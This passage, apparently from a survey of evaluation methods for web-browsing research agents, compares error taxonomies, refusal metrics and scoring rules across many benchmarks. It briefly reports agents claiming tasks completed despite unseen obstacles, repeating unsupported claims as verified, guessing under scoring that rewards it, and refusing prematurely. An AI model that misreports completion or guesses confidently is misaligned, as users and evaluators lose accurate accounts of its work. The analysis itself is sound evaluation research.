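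Lee and colleagues examined agents' failures on the open web but did not report what share of them occurred at each stage. They gave each agent up to ten searches per question on 300 questions that native Korean speakers had written and checked. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 45.7% correctly. The researchers concluded from the failed trajectories that many errors arise after the agent has retrieved relevant evidence. In one case, the agent had to find a K-pop group that met several conditions. It searched for each condition separately but never used the results to narrow down a single list of candidates. It answered "Winner", which fails the condition about album releases, instead of "Ladies' Code".

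More searching didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches on the questions it got wrong and 7.1 on those it got right, but this may be because harder questions require more searching. Lee and colleagues tested the effect more directly by doubling the search limit to 20 for two models on a sample of 100 questions. One model's accuracy went from 29% to 28% and the other's from 12% to 16%. With so few questions and models, the test can't rule out a modest benefit.

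### What counts as having seen the evidence

All these analyses depend on knowing which pages contain the evidence, and a list of gold pages may be incomplete. For instance, FIBA's press release and GMA Network's match report both name the winner and the MVP of the FIBA Asia Cup 2025, but the list might contain only the press release. An agent that opens only the match report and confuses the tournament's MVP with the MVP of the final has made a reading error. The three-way rule would classify the run as a retrieval or selection failure because the agent never opened the listed page. The five-category scheme would classify it correctly, since Xavier Cooks's name is in the text the agent gathered.

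Even in a fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus, annotators can miss a page that states the same fact. An evaluator could reduce this error by searching the pages the agent opened for the reference answer before assigning a class. The search would find other pages with the same name or date, but also pages that mention the name in an unrelated context.

The three-way rule is also difficult to apply to questions that need several pages, because it treats a run as having reached the evidence once the agent has opened a single gold page. Suppose a question asks for the advisor of a student mentioned in the news. An agent might open the news item, fail to find the student's own page, and guess the advisor's name. Under the three-way rule this is a synthesis failure, although the agent never saw the advisor's name. Under the stricter condition that Huang and colleagues used, it is a failure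 to reach the required pages. This may partly explain why synthesis failures are so common on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where answers depend on several articles. Recording how many gold pages the agent opened would separate runs that missed a required page from runs that opened them all and still failed.

An agent can open the right page without seeing the relevant passage. Sieve opens individual sections, so an agent can read about a person's early life when the answer is under their later career, and the rule still counts the gold page as opened. In other systems, the software may have deleted the page from the model's input before the model writes the answer. Checking whether the final input contained the passage would be more exact, but it requires annotators to mark passages as well as pages.

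Synthesis failures, like WebWalker's reasoning errors, include every kind of misuse of the evidence, while the five-category scheme separates these kinds. Evaluators can combine the two approaches by checking the log to see whether the agent reached the evidence, then using the five categories to label the answers from runs where it did.

A failure at the reading stage may still be related to search, because people seem to misread pages while searching that they can understand when given them directly. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, people who used the same search tool as the agents answered 82.2% of the MADQA questions correctly, the same share as Gemini 3 Pro. On the questions that only the model got right, 64% of the people's failures were comprehension errors. When the researchers gave people the right pages from the start, accuracy rose to 99.4% and comprehension errors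 almost disappeared.

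## Labelling what the agent did during the run

An agent may never open a gold page because it wrote vague queries, met a site that blocks automated visitors, or stopped after two searches when it could have made fifty. To find out why, some researchers go through the trajectory step by step and label what the agent did.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates system-level errors, which are mistakes or obstacles in using the tools, from task-level errors, which are mistakes in deciding what to search for, what to read and when to stop.

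### Tool errors and search errors

The scheme has ten kinds of system-level error. Two occur when the software cannot act on the agent's call because the call is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist. Five concern searches, such as a query that is full of stray symbols or contains the agent's own notes. The remaining three concern pages the agent can't read because the link is dead, the content is a video, or the site blocks automated access.

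The most common error is using a tool for something it can't do. In one example, the agent wrote "Open the page", then typed the page's full address into a search tool, which returns only a list of results. A related error is choosing the wrong specialised tool, such as a Wikipedia tool to look up a research preprint.

Five task-level errors apply to agents that look for a short answer: ignoring evidence already retrieved, relying on search-result snippets without opening the pages, stopping too early, following irrelevant paths, and writing poor queries. Three others apply to agents that write long reports: overlooking contradictions between sources, drifting from the instructions, and adding claims that the sources don't support.

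To find system-level errors, Yu and colleagues used a program with fixed parsing rules to extract each tool call and the reasoning that preceded it. GPT-5 then compared what the agent meant to do with the call it made. For task-level errors, the researchers first read a sample of trajectories to work out the categories. GPT-5 then labelled each whole run, using the question and the reference answer. The researchers don't report checking GPT-5's labels against human labels. Their printed instructions for task-level labelling include a category for missing information that their results lack, and omit ignored evidence and reliance on snippets, which the results contain. The published counts probably come from another version of the instructions.

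The short-answer tests used GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model trained for long series of tool calls. Both ran in the MiroFlow framework on 403 questions. Of these, 100 came from BrowseComp, 100 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, 100 from XBench-DS (a Chinese benchmark that requires repeated searching), and 103 from the text-only part of GAIA (a benchmark for general-purpose assistants).

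Yu and colleagues write that the agent had only two tools, one for searching and one for fetching pages. But the judge's instructions list several more, including tools for Wikipedia and for archived pages. If the agent couldn't use those, the judge may have faulted it for not choosing them.

### Many tool errors, many correct answers

Yu and colleagues report system-level errors for MiroThinker-30B only.

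| Benchmark | Steps | Steps without a system-level error | Most common error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4,666 | 75.1% | Tool used for the wrong purpose (434 steps) | 17.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 6,170 | 78.8% | Blocked page (437) | 42.0% |
| GAIA | 4,362 | 27.9% | Tool used for the wrong purpose (1,227) | 63.1% |
| XBench-DS | 4,376 | 62.8% | Tool used for the wrong purpose (650) | 73.0% |

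On GAIA, nearly three steps in four contained an error, yet the agent answered most questions correctly. On BrowseComp, three steps in four were free of error and it answered 17% correctly. (The paper's text names XBench-DS as the benchmark with the highest concentration of these errors, but by its own figures GAIA's error rate was almost twice as high.)

This doesn't prove that tool errors are harmless, because BrowseComp questions are much harder. A fair test would compare runs with many errors to runs with few on the same questions, which the paper doesn't do. Still, a single tool error might do little harm. An agent that searches for a web address instead of opening it gets a useless list of results, but it can open the page at the next step. Agents take more than 40 steps per question on average, which gives them plenty of room to recover, and Yu and colleagues observe that they often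 do.

Only 46 of the 19,574 steps contained a call that the software couldn't parse, so models of this kind rarely get the format wrong. Blocked pages made up a third of the errors on both BrowseComp sets. Blocks depend on the site and the connection, and better reasoning wouldn't remove them. An evaluator who saw only that the agent never reached the gold page might wrongly blame its search strategy.

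### Which search errors each model makes

The table adds up the task-level labels across the four benchmarks.

| Task-level label | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence already retrieved | 50 | 6 |
| Relied on snippets | 34 | 38 |
| Stopped too early | 18 | 174 |
| Followed irrelevant paths | 26 | 5 |
| Wrote poor queries | 79 | 67 |
| No error | 198 | 113 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini is reluctant to keep searching, while MiroThinker-30B searches persistently but writes poor queries and overlooks what it finds. The claim about GPT-5-mini is well supported overall, since 60% of its errors come from stopping early. Poor queries account for 38% of MiroThinker-30B's errors and are its most common error only on the two BrowseComp sets. On XBench-DS, 18 of its 28 errors came from ignoring evidence.

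The pattern also depends on the questions. On BrowseComp, GPT-5-mini's most common error was also poor queries, which occurred in 41 runs, compared with 20 for early stopping. Someone who tested both models only on BrowseComp would conclude that they have the same main weakness.

MiroThinker-30B's labels add up to 106 on BrowseComp and 96 on BrowseComp-ZH, although each set has 100 questions. These discrepancies are too small to change which error is most common on either benchmark.

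Yu and colleagues compared 100 long reports by Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, with 100 by Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash. Open Deep Research drifted from its instructions in 51 reports and Step Deep Research in 7. Step Deep Research overlooked contradictions more often, in 23 reports against 10. One report on the economic effects of small airports put an airport's direct spending at $153 million without mentioning that a search result in the same run gave $295 million. Because the two systems differ in both framework and model, the comparison can't show which accounts for the difference in errors.

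### Does good conduct predict a correct answer?

Yu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between accuracy and the share of runs without a task-level error. They take this correlation as confirmation that their categories are valid.

| Benchmark | MiroThinker-30B: no error | MiroThinker-30B: correct | GPT-5-mini: no error | GPT-5-mini: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 17.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
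| BrowseComp-ZH | 45.0% | 42.0% | 27.0% | 29.0% |
| GAIA | 62.1% | 63.1% | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| XBench-DS | 72.0% | 73.0% | 19.0% | 41.0% |

In seven of the eight pairs, the two figures differ by less than five percentage points. That is suspiciously close for two separate measurements, and the judge's instructions may explain why. The judge sees the reference answer and may label a run a success only if the agent retrieved everything needed to match it. So the judge has to find an error whenever the answer is wrong and has little reason to look for one otherwise. The correlation therefore comes partly from the judging procedure and can't validate the categories.

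*SearchAtlas* (2026) offers a better test, because its measure of conduct isn't defined by the reference answer. It uses the log to reconstruct which earlier results each search drew on and which searches contributed to the answer. A run scores well if its evidence is organised in the way the question requires, if the searches behind the answer cover the question's conditions, and if the answer doesn't rest on unsupported parametric knowledge. Conduct was related to correctness, though far from perfectly. In pairs of runs by the same agent, one correct and one wrong, the correct run scored higher 84–86% of the time, depending on the benchmark, when averaged over five agents, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

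The same experiments show why a count of errors can mislead. On BrowseComp, whether any of the agent's searches had used a condition from the question made no difference to the prediction. A measure that counted only searches that contributed to the answer ranked 76% of pairs correctly. Mistakes on a path the agent abandoned may not matter, and good searches may not matter either if the agent never uses their results.

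### Errors in runs that end correctly

The exception in Yu and colleagues' figures is GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS. It had 41 correct runs, but only 19 runs had no error label, so at least 22 correct runs had one. Only six runs in that set had a label other than early stopping, so the judge must have labelled at least 16 of the correct runs as stopping too early.

In such a run, the agent may have guessed the answer or recalled it from training, in which case it might fail on a similar question. Or it may have had enough evidence, while the judge expected more searching than the question needed. The run gets the same label in all three cases, but only guessing and recall are reasons to distrust the agent.

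Errors are common in successful runs even under a stricter definition. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, divided 2,790 runs into spans, each covering one local goal such as checking a source. Experts marked a span as an error only if it contained a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected didn't count. By this standard, 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones contained an error.

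In one successful run, the agent had to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in two years. A subordinate agent reported a matching historian, but the log contains no searches behind the claim, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent repeated the claim as verified and gave the correct title. An evaluation of the final answer alone would miss the unsupported claim, as would the scheme published with V-GEMS, which assigns error labels only to failed answers.

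Retrieval was the agents' most common activity, but only 2.9% of retrieval spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates or committed to an answer. Yu and colleagues instead emphasise poor queries, and much of this difference comes from how errors are defined. Under the experts' rules, a fruitless search is harmless unless the agent builds on it, whereas a judge using Yu and colleagues' categories can choose repeated fruitless searches as the label for the whole run.

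*SearchAtlas* also includes an audit of 100 runs in which the score for the agent's conduct did not match the outcome. In 32 of them, the agent scored low but reached the correct answer. More of these involved excessive searching, such as near-duplicate queries, than a shortcut through parametric knowledge. The other 68 runs had high scores and wrong answers. In one, the agent linked the question's clues to Bruno Mars without evidence, then gathered material about him in an orderly way while ignoring facts that ruled him out.

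### Categories discovered from the runs

A fixed list directs the judge towards the errors the list's creators expected. Yu and colleagues also let their judge report new kinds of system-level error, which it did for 50 steps. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) started without a list. People recruited online each submitted a task, and two agents with randomly chosen models carried it out on the live web. The same person then marked each step the agents took as correct or incorrect and explained what had gone wrong.

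Two automatic methods then grouped these comments. In one, GPT-4o proposed short descriptions that fitted one comment but not others. The software clustered the descriptions and kept those that best helped a second model reconstruct the original comments. The other method used a different tool and found similar groups.

The results depended on how many groups the researchers asked for. Trouble with cookie banners appeared with five groups, but trouble with captchas only with fifteen. Many groups weren't failures at all, such as "Concise task structure" and "Travel-related task focus". The method produced candidates, and the researchers still had to pick out the ones worth studying. They chose captchas, pop-up banners and direct navigation, in which an agent goes straight to a web address instead of searching first. For each, they built a set of tasks meant to provoke the behaviour:

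- **Captchas.** On 220 tasks involving a travel site that reliably showed a captcha, the models responded differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to another website in 60% of the tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 5% and tried the widest range of ways to reach the original site.
- **Pop-up banners.** On 80 tasks involving the BBC's website, DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, never detected the privacy banner. It nevertheless marked 54% of the tasks as completed, more than any other model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the banner every time but closed it in only 7.5% of cases.
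- **Direct navigation.** This had looked common, with 77 of 218 annotated examples in the group. On 100 trivia questions, however, the five models went straight to Wikipedia in only 1 of 500 runs and usually searched Google. Trivia questions may simply not prompt the behaviour, so the test can't show how often it causes failures.

Targeted tests like this turn loosely grouped complaints into a rate that can be compared between models. The pop-up test also showed that the model that reports success most often can be the one that sees the obstacle least often, which the original comments could not have shown reliably. But the categories may not apply to other agents. Anupam and colleagues point out that the categories depend on the browser software, and that an agent using a different connection might encounter fewer captchas.

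Grouping can also expose faults that can't be seen in any single run. *Taxi* (2026) describes five such cases from agents in production. In one, agents repeatedly called a tool that wasn't installed, then gave up on that line of work. Because the same sequence recurred across runs, the developers could trace it to the environment's set-up. In another, the agents worked around the problem and often completed the task, so the problem wasn't visible in the outcomes.

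Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that every system needs categories derived from its own runs, because no general list can anticipate its roles and subject matter. They used language models to derive categories for six domains and compared the lists. On average, two lists shared only 14% of their combined categories. On runs that experts had labelled, the derived categories matched the experts' labels more closely than the benchmark's hand-written list did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68 against 0.52.

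Some of the low overlap may come from arbitrary differences in how a model names and divides categories. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that fixed lists still perform well by comparison, and in some of their tests one did as well as the derived categories. A fixed list also lets researchers compare agents. If every system has its own categories, nobody can tell whether one agent stops early more often than another.

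### The cost of finding one root cause

Conduct labels add the most information when a run never reached the evidence, because a retrieval failure could mean a blocked page, a poor query or a search that ended too soon. But they take a lot of expert time. In the study of 2,790 runs, seven experts each spent over 300 hours, or about 45 minutes of expert time per run, even though language models had proposed the errors first. A program can instantly assign a retrieval or selection failure from the log once the gold pages are known.

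Automatic labelling is cheaper but often wrong. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs and had annotators mark the critical step in each, defined as the earliest decision that established the failure, so that correcting it would have made the right answer reachable. Its best system, running on GPT-5.5, found the exact step in 44.9% of the runs and the right cause, out of six, in 54.8%. It took about three and a half minutes and 276,000 input tokens per run. A simpler method that read the run step by step used three times as many tokens and did worse. In the benchmark by Wang, Feng and colleagues, the best system found the first error in only 24% of runs.

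Liang and colleagues also object to categories like those of Yu and colleagues. They consider poor queries and early stopping to be symptoms, and think a label should name the mechanism behind them. For example, an agent may stop early because it never looked for a crucial source, or because it settled on a candidate that matched only some of the clues. Yu and colleagues would give both runs the same label, while Liang and colleagues would call the first a gap in search coverage and the second mismanagement of candidates.

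Later steps can obscure the cause further. The agents in Liang and colleagues' collection made another 16.7 tool calls on average after the critical step. A judge could find many poor queries among them, all of which followed from the earlier mistake. However, the distinction between symptom and mechanism isn't always sharp. "Never searched for the crucial source" describes the agent's conduct, and one could still ask why the agent didn't search.

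Some failures have no single cause. Liang and colleagues discarded failed runs in which several independent errors mattered about equally, so their accuracy figures apply only to runs where the annotators could identify one critical step. Lee and colleagues describe a pattern they call candidate capture, in which an agent settles on a wrong candidate and then searches only around it. This pattern combines two failures, choosing the wrong search result and losing track of the question's conditions. Yu and colleagues allowed several labels for each long report, and 43 of the 200 reports received more than one. For short answers they recorded one label per run, so a run that began with a poor query and ended too early is counted under only one of those errors.

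## When giving no answer counts as an error

The simplest way to sort runs is to record only whether each answer was right, wrong or absent. This requires neither the log nor a list of gold pages, and it works for any agent on any benchmark. It also shows a tradeoff that a single accuracy figure does not show. An agent that answers more questions usually gets more of them right, but it also gives its users more false answers.

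### Right, wrong or unanswered

Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *ASSISTANTBENCH*, reported results in this way for 214 time-consuming web tasks, such as finding gyms near a New York park that have classes before 7 a.m. They give each system's answer rate, which is the share of questions for which it gave any answer, and its accuracy when answering, which is its average score on those questions alone. The product of the two is the overall accuracy:

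accuracy = answer rate × accuracy when answering

The paper's own agent, SPA, answered 35.9% of the test questions and scored 30.9% on the ones it answered, so its accuracy was 0.359 × 0.309 = 11.1%. The table compares SPA with SeeAct, the agent it builds on, and with a closed-book model, which has no web access and answers from what it learned in training. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo.

| System | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy | Points lost on answered questions, per 100 questions |
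|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 15.5% | 26.3% | 4.1% | 11.4 |
| SPA | 35.9% | 30.9% | 11.1% | 24.8 |
| Closed-book model | 89.5% | 24.8% | 22.2% | 67.3 |
| SPA, then closed-book model | 91.7% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 66.5 |

The last column is the answer rate minus the accuracy. It counts points and not wrong answers, because AssistantBench gives partial credit.

The closed-book model had twice SPA's accuracy because it answered two and a half times as many questions, although its answers were less reliable. In the last row, the closed-book model serves as a fallback, answering only when SPA doesn't. This raised accuracy from 11.1% to 25.2%, the highest in the test, but the points lost on answered questions rose from about 25 to about 66 per 100 questions. The fallback added 55.8 answers per 100 questions, and those answers scored about 25% on average.

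Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. Someone who checks every suggestion may welcome the extra answers, but someone who acts on them unchecked may not. Counting the three outcomes separately shows this trade-off but can't determine which result is better. It also groups all unanswered questions together, regardless of why the agent didn't answer.

### Why a run ends without an answer

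Wang and colleagues take a refusal as a sign that the agent stopped too early after failing to navigate the site. An agent can fail to answer for several other reasons, and its final output often looks the same in each case.

| Cause | Typical output | How an evaluator could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early after failed navigation | "I could not find this." | The agent had steps left and links it had not tried. |
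| Step or context limit reached | Empty or cut off | The log shows that the limit ended the run. |
| Crash | Empty | The log contains a software error. |
| Blocked page | "I could not access the page." | The site returned a captcha or an error. |
| Answer seen but not returned | "I could not find this." | A page the agent opened contains the answer. |
| Information doesn't exist | "I could not find this." | The question's creators know that it has no answer. |
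| Safety refusal | A decline that cites possible harm | The agent states the reason. |

Yoran and colleagues classified by hand the errors their agents made on the 33 tasks of their development set. The published percentages are consistent with 30 errors for SPA and 33 for SeeAct.

| Cause | SPA | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| No answer: navigation error | 36.7% (11) | 63.6% (21) |
| No answer: could not operate the page | 23.3% (7) | 18.2% (6) |
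| No answer: technical failure | 16.7% (5) | 9.1% (3) |
| No answer: saw the answer but did not return it | 3.3% (1) | 6.1% (2) |
| Wrong answer | 20.0% (6) | 3.0% (1) |

Wang and colleagues' interpretation fits the unanswered tasks caused by navigation errors, which are 11 of SPA's 24 and 21 of SeeAct's 32. It fits more unanswered tasks if failing to click the right element also counts as a navigation error, since that too can keep an agent from the page it needs. But a better strategy for exploring websites would not have prevented the five SPA cases caused by technical failures, such as the software being unable to take a screenshot.

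With so few tasks, one run changes SPA's percentages by more than three points. The categories also leave out some of the causes above. Both agents had to stop after 30 steps, but Yoran and colleagues have no category for runs that reached the limit. They probably counted many of these runs as navigation errors, since their example of a navigation error is SPA scrolling up and down the same page in a loop.

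The answer rate also depends on the software around the model. SeeAct doesn't produce a final answer, so the researchers extracted one by hand from its written reasoning. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026), the researchers prompted agents for an answer by telling them they had reached the maximum length of text they could handle. For one agent, the required format allowed only a short factual answer without explanation, which left little room to say that the evidence was missing. Such a prompt may lead an agent to guess when it would otherwise have given no answer, even though the model is the same.

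The counter in V-GEMS also keeps the agent from stopping until it has as many items as the question requires. If a question requires five papers and the site lists only four, the agent can't follow the counter's rule and also report that there are only four.

Some evaluators deliberately group the different causes of a missing answer together. *APEx* (2026), a paper on research agents that learn from earlier runs, includes a prompt for a judge that scores whether the agent produced a substantive answer. An agent fails this single check if it gives up halfway, doesn't attempt an answer, replies that the answer can't be found, or reports an error. The score shows that the user got no substantive answer, but a developer would have to read the log to find out why.

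Agents can also be told to give their reasons for not answering. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) describes a Wikipedia agent that is instructed to ask for clarification if the question lacks crucial information, point out a false assumption, say that a question makes no sense, name a safety concern, or admit that it doesn't know enough. A stated reason makes safety refusals easy to separate from the rest. It is less useful for diagnosing a failed search, because an agent that overlooked the answer on an open page will report that it found nothing.

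### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

Most benchmarks give a refusal the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Suppose an agent believes its best guess is right with probability *p*. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or refusal earns 0, the agent can expect *p* points on average from guessing, so guessing is better than refusing whenever *p* is above zero.

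Even an agent that has searched the web and found nothing convincing does better by naming its best candidate than by admitting that the search failed.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the instructions to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with a threshold of 0.9 it costs 9.

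Under such a rule, the AssistantBench ranking changes. At *t* = 0.5, SPA would score 11.1 − 24.8 = −13.7 per 100 questions, and the version with the fallback would score 25.2 − 66.5 = −41.3. A program that never answered would score 0, more than either. The fallback would raise the score only if *t* were below about 0.25, because its extra answers scored about 25%. However, nobody had told these systems about a penalty, and they might have answered fewer questions if someone had.

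The arithmetic shows only what an agent should do to maximise its score. The scoring affects a model's behaviour only if developers train the model on such scores or use them to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues believe that developers do this, and that it helps explain why models still invent facts after training meant to prevent it. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The marking scale of the tenth, WildBench, may still rank such an answer below one containing invented facts. None of the ten tests web browsing, but the marking prompts for WebWalker and V-GEMS also allow only two grades, correct and incorrect.

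*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out a gap in this argument. Kalai and colleagues say a model may state something false because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training rewarded it for not abstaining, but their analysis doesn't separate the two causes empirically. One rival explanation is training from human ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work on this kind of training, in which people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. That preference could favour confident answers even if every benchmark gave credit for refusing.

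Training experiments offer more direct evidence that incentives can change how often a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. This doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's agents comes from benchmark scores.

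Stating a threshold in the prompt seems to work less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models, using 1,000 short questions and no web search. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

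Moon also checked the decisions for consistency. A model that follows the rule may answer a question at a low threshold and decline it at a high one, but never the reverse. Without the added line, up to 40% of a model's decisions on individual questions broke this pattern across thresholds. Larger models may do better. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues report in a 2026 version of their paper that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four scored below a policy of always abstaining at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

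Moon's result means that evaluators of browsing agents can learn little from a refusal rate without knowing the prompt that produced it. An agent may refuse often because it recognizes the limits of its evidence, or just because its instructions mention refusing.

### Questions without a findable answer

When every question in a benchmark has an answer on the web, a refusal can only lower the score. To find out whether an agent refuses at the right time, evaluators need questions for which refusing is correct.

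In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar topic and length, so that superficial features wouldn't give away which were which. For example, they matched the question about tiger eggs with one about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

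The study tested nine models with and without a search tool that covered Wikipedia and allowed up to ten searches per question. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable questions, the models correctly withheld an answer 54.7% of the time without search and 47.7% with it. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one improved slightly.

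More searching didn't help the models recognise an unanswerable question. When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its correct refusals kept declining. They suggest this is because web pages mostly record what people know and rarely state that something is unknown. Of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13–22% indicated that there was no answer.

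Six models withheld an answer in 89–99% of cases when all the retrieved documents indicated that the question had no answer, but in only 16–20% when all of them seemed to support some answer. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since a famous unsolved problem is easier to recognise and more likely to have a page that calls it unsolved. When the researchers added ten artificial documents per question indicating that it had no answer, correct refusals rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search tool ranked the new documents too low.

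Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the instructions said that models could withhold an answer to unanswerable questions, correct refusals by the same six models rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. This is a clear gain on a mixed set of questions, but a developer using a benchmark with only answerable questions would see just the 1.5-point loss and might discard the prompt.

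These questions still differ from the ones browsing agents usually fail to answer. A careful reader can tell without opening a page that tigers don't lay eggs. But if an agent can't find a workshop's deadline, the reader can't tell from the question whether the site never published the date or the agent missed it.

### Justified and premature refusals

*Demystifying deep search* (2025) examines this second situation. The researchers tested 25 models on 200 questions in a closed copy of Wikipedia. Each question requires the agent to follow a chain of pages. To find the father of the footballer Kane Cornes, for example, an agent can go from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. The researchers masked names so that the agent could find each page in the chain only through the one before it.

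For every run, they checked whether the agent had enough evidence to answer. They counted the evidence as enough if the agent had visited all the pages in the chain, if it could supply the missing links from parametric knowledge when asked about them separately, or if an LLM judge could answer the question from the pages the agent had visited. The runs fall into four cases, depending on whether the agent had enough evidence and whether it answered.

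| | Agent answered | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough evidence** | It used the evidence, well or badly. | It refused although it could have answered. |
| **Not enough evidence** | It guessed. | Its evidence justified the refusal. |

The researchers summarise refusals in an F1 score, which is high only if an agent refuses in most runs that lack evidence and seldom in the others:

F1 = 2 × justified refusals / (runs without enough evidence + all refusals)

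GPT-5 had enough evidence in 79% of its runs, which leaves 42 without. Its score of 8.9% is consistent with 3 refusals, 2 of them justified, since 2 × 2 / (42 + 3) = 0.089. If so, it answered in 40 of the 42 runs where it should have refused. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best score, 54.0%, which is consistent with refusing in 41 of 91 runs where it lacked enough evidence and in 20 runs where it had enough.

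A high score for refusals doesn't mean an agent is more reliable overall. Doubao-1.6-Flash refused far more often than GPT-5, but it answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5. It also gave more wrong answers, about 112 to GPT-5's 96 or so on the counts above. To keep an agent from doing well by refusing everything, the researchers average the refusal score with a similar score for the use of evidence, then multiply the result by the share of runs in which the agent had enough evidence.

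This test measures whether a refusal fits the evidence the agent has gathered, not whether the agent should have gathered more. All 200 questions have answers in the closed copy, but an agent that gives up after one search and reports that it found nothing still gets credit for a justified refusal. Wang and colleagues would call the same run premature. Both descriptions are accurate, because the agent had too little evidence to answer but should have kept searching.

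The benchmark paper *DeepSearchQA* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as a choice between "I have not found it yet" and "It does not exist". An evaluator can check the first claim against the log of the agent's search, but can check the second only by knowing what the web contains.

Experiments outside browsing suggest a way to supply that knowledge. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct option and once with another wrong option in its place. Declining to answer the first version is a false abstention, and choosing an option in the second is a false commitment. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used a similar method for questions about long documents, keeping the question the same but hiding or corrupting the pages that contained the evidence.

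An evaluator could do the same for browsing agents with a fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus, by running each question once with its gold pages and once without them. An agent that answers correctly in the first run and refuses in the second has responded to the evidence. One that refuses in both may be cautious, and one that answers in both may be guessing or recalling the answer from training. The evaluator would have to remove every page that supports the answer, including any not listed as gold, and leave out questions that models can answer from memory.

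The paired runs would also help evaluators judge whether an agent searched enough before refusing. Suppose agents typically need 20 searches to reach the gold page when it is there. If an agent refuses after 3 searches in the run without the page, the refusal is correct but premature, because the agent had no good reason yet to think the page was missing. A refusal after 40 searches would be well founded. Evaluators can't make this comparison on the open web, so they would have to use their own judgement to decide how many searches are enough.

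A benchmark needs both answerable and unanswerable questions because an agent that always refuses would get every unanswerable one right. Accuracy on the answerable questions does not show how often an agent answers when it should refuse. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, two Gemini models differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy but by 42 points in how often they answered questions whose correct answer the researchers had removed. Adding a "none" option reduced such false answers for all 11 models and increased false abstentions for 10 of them. A benchmark for browsing agents would therefore have to give every agent the same permission to refuse. It would also have to report crashes, exhausted limits and safety refusals separately from statements that the answer could not be found.

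## Telling a fabricated answer from a misread page

When an agent answers without enough evidence, it may produce a name from its parametric knowledge or pick up the wrong name from a page it has read. The five-category scheme counts the first as a hallucination and the second as an incorrect answer.

Fabricated answers and misread pages need different remedies. A cleaner copy of the page might be enough if a model mixes up the rows of a table, but it won't help much if the model relies on memorized information instead of the page. Users who open the page can find the row that the agent misread and see the mistake, but they can't trace an invented name to any source.

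Evaluators can't observe where a model got a fact, so Wang and colleagues have a judge check whether the fact appears anywhere in the text the model gathered.

### The "Japan" example

Wang and colleagues call "Japan" a hallucination when it is given as the runner-up in the FIBA Asia Cup 2025, because Japan isn't in the 2025 row of the results table. But their labelling prompt refers to all the gathered text, and the 2025 row is only one line of the page they cite as the source.

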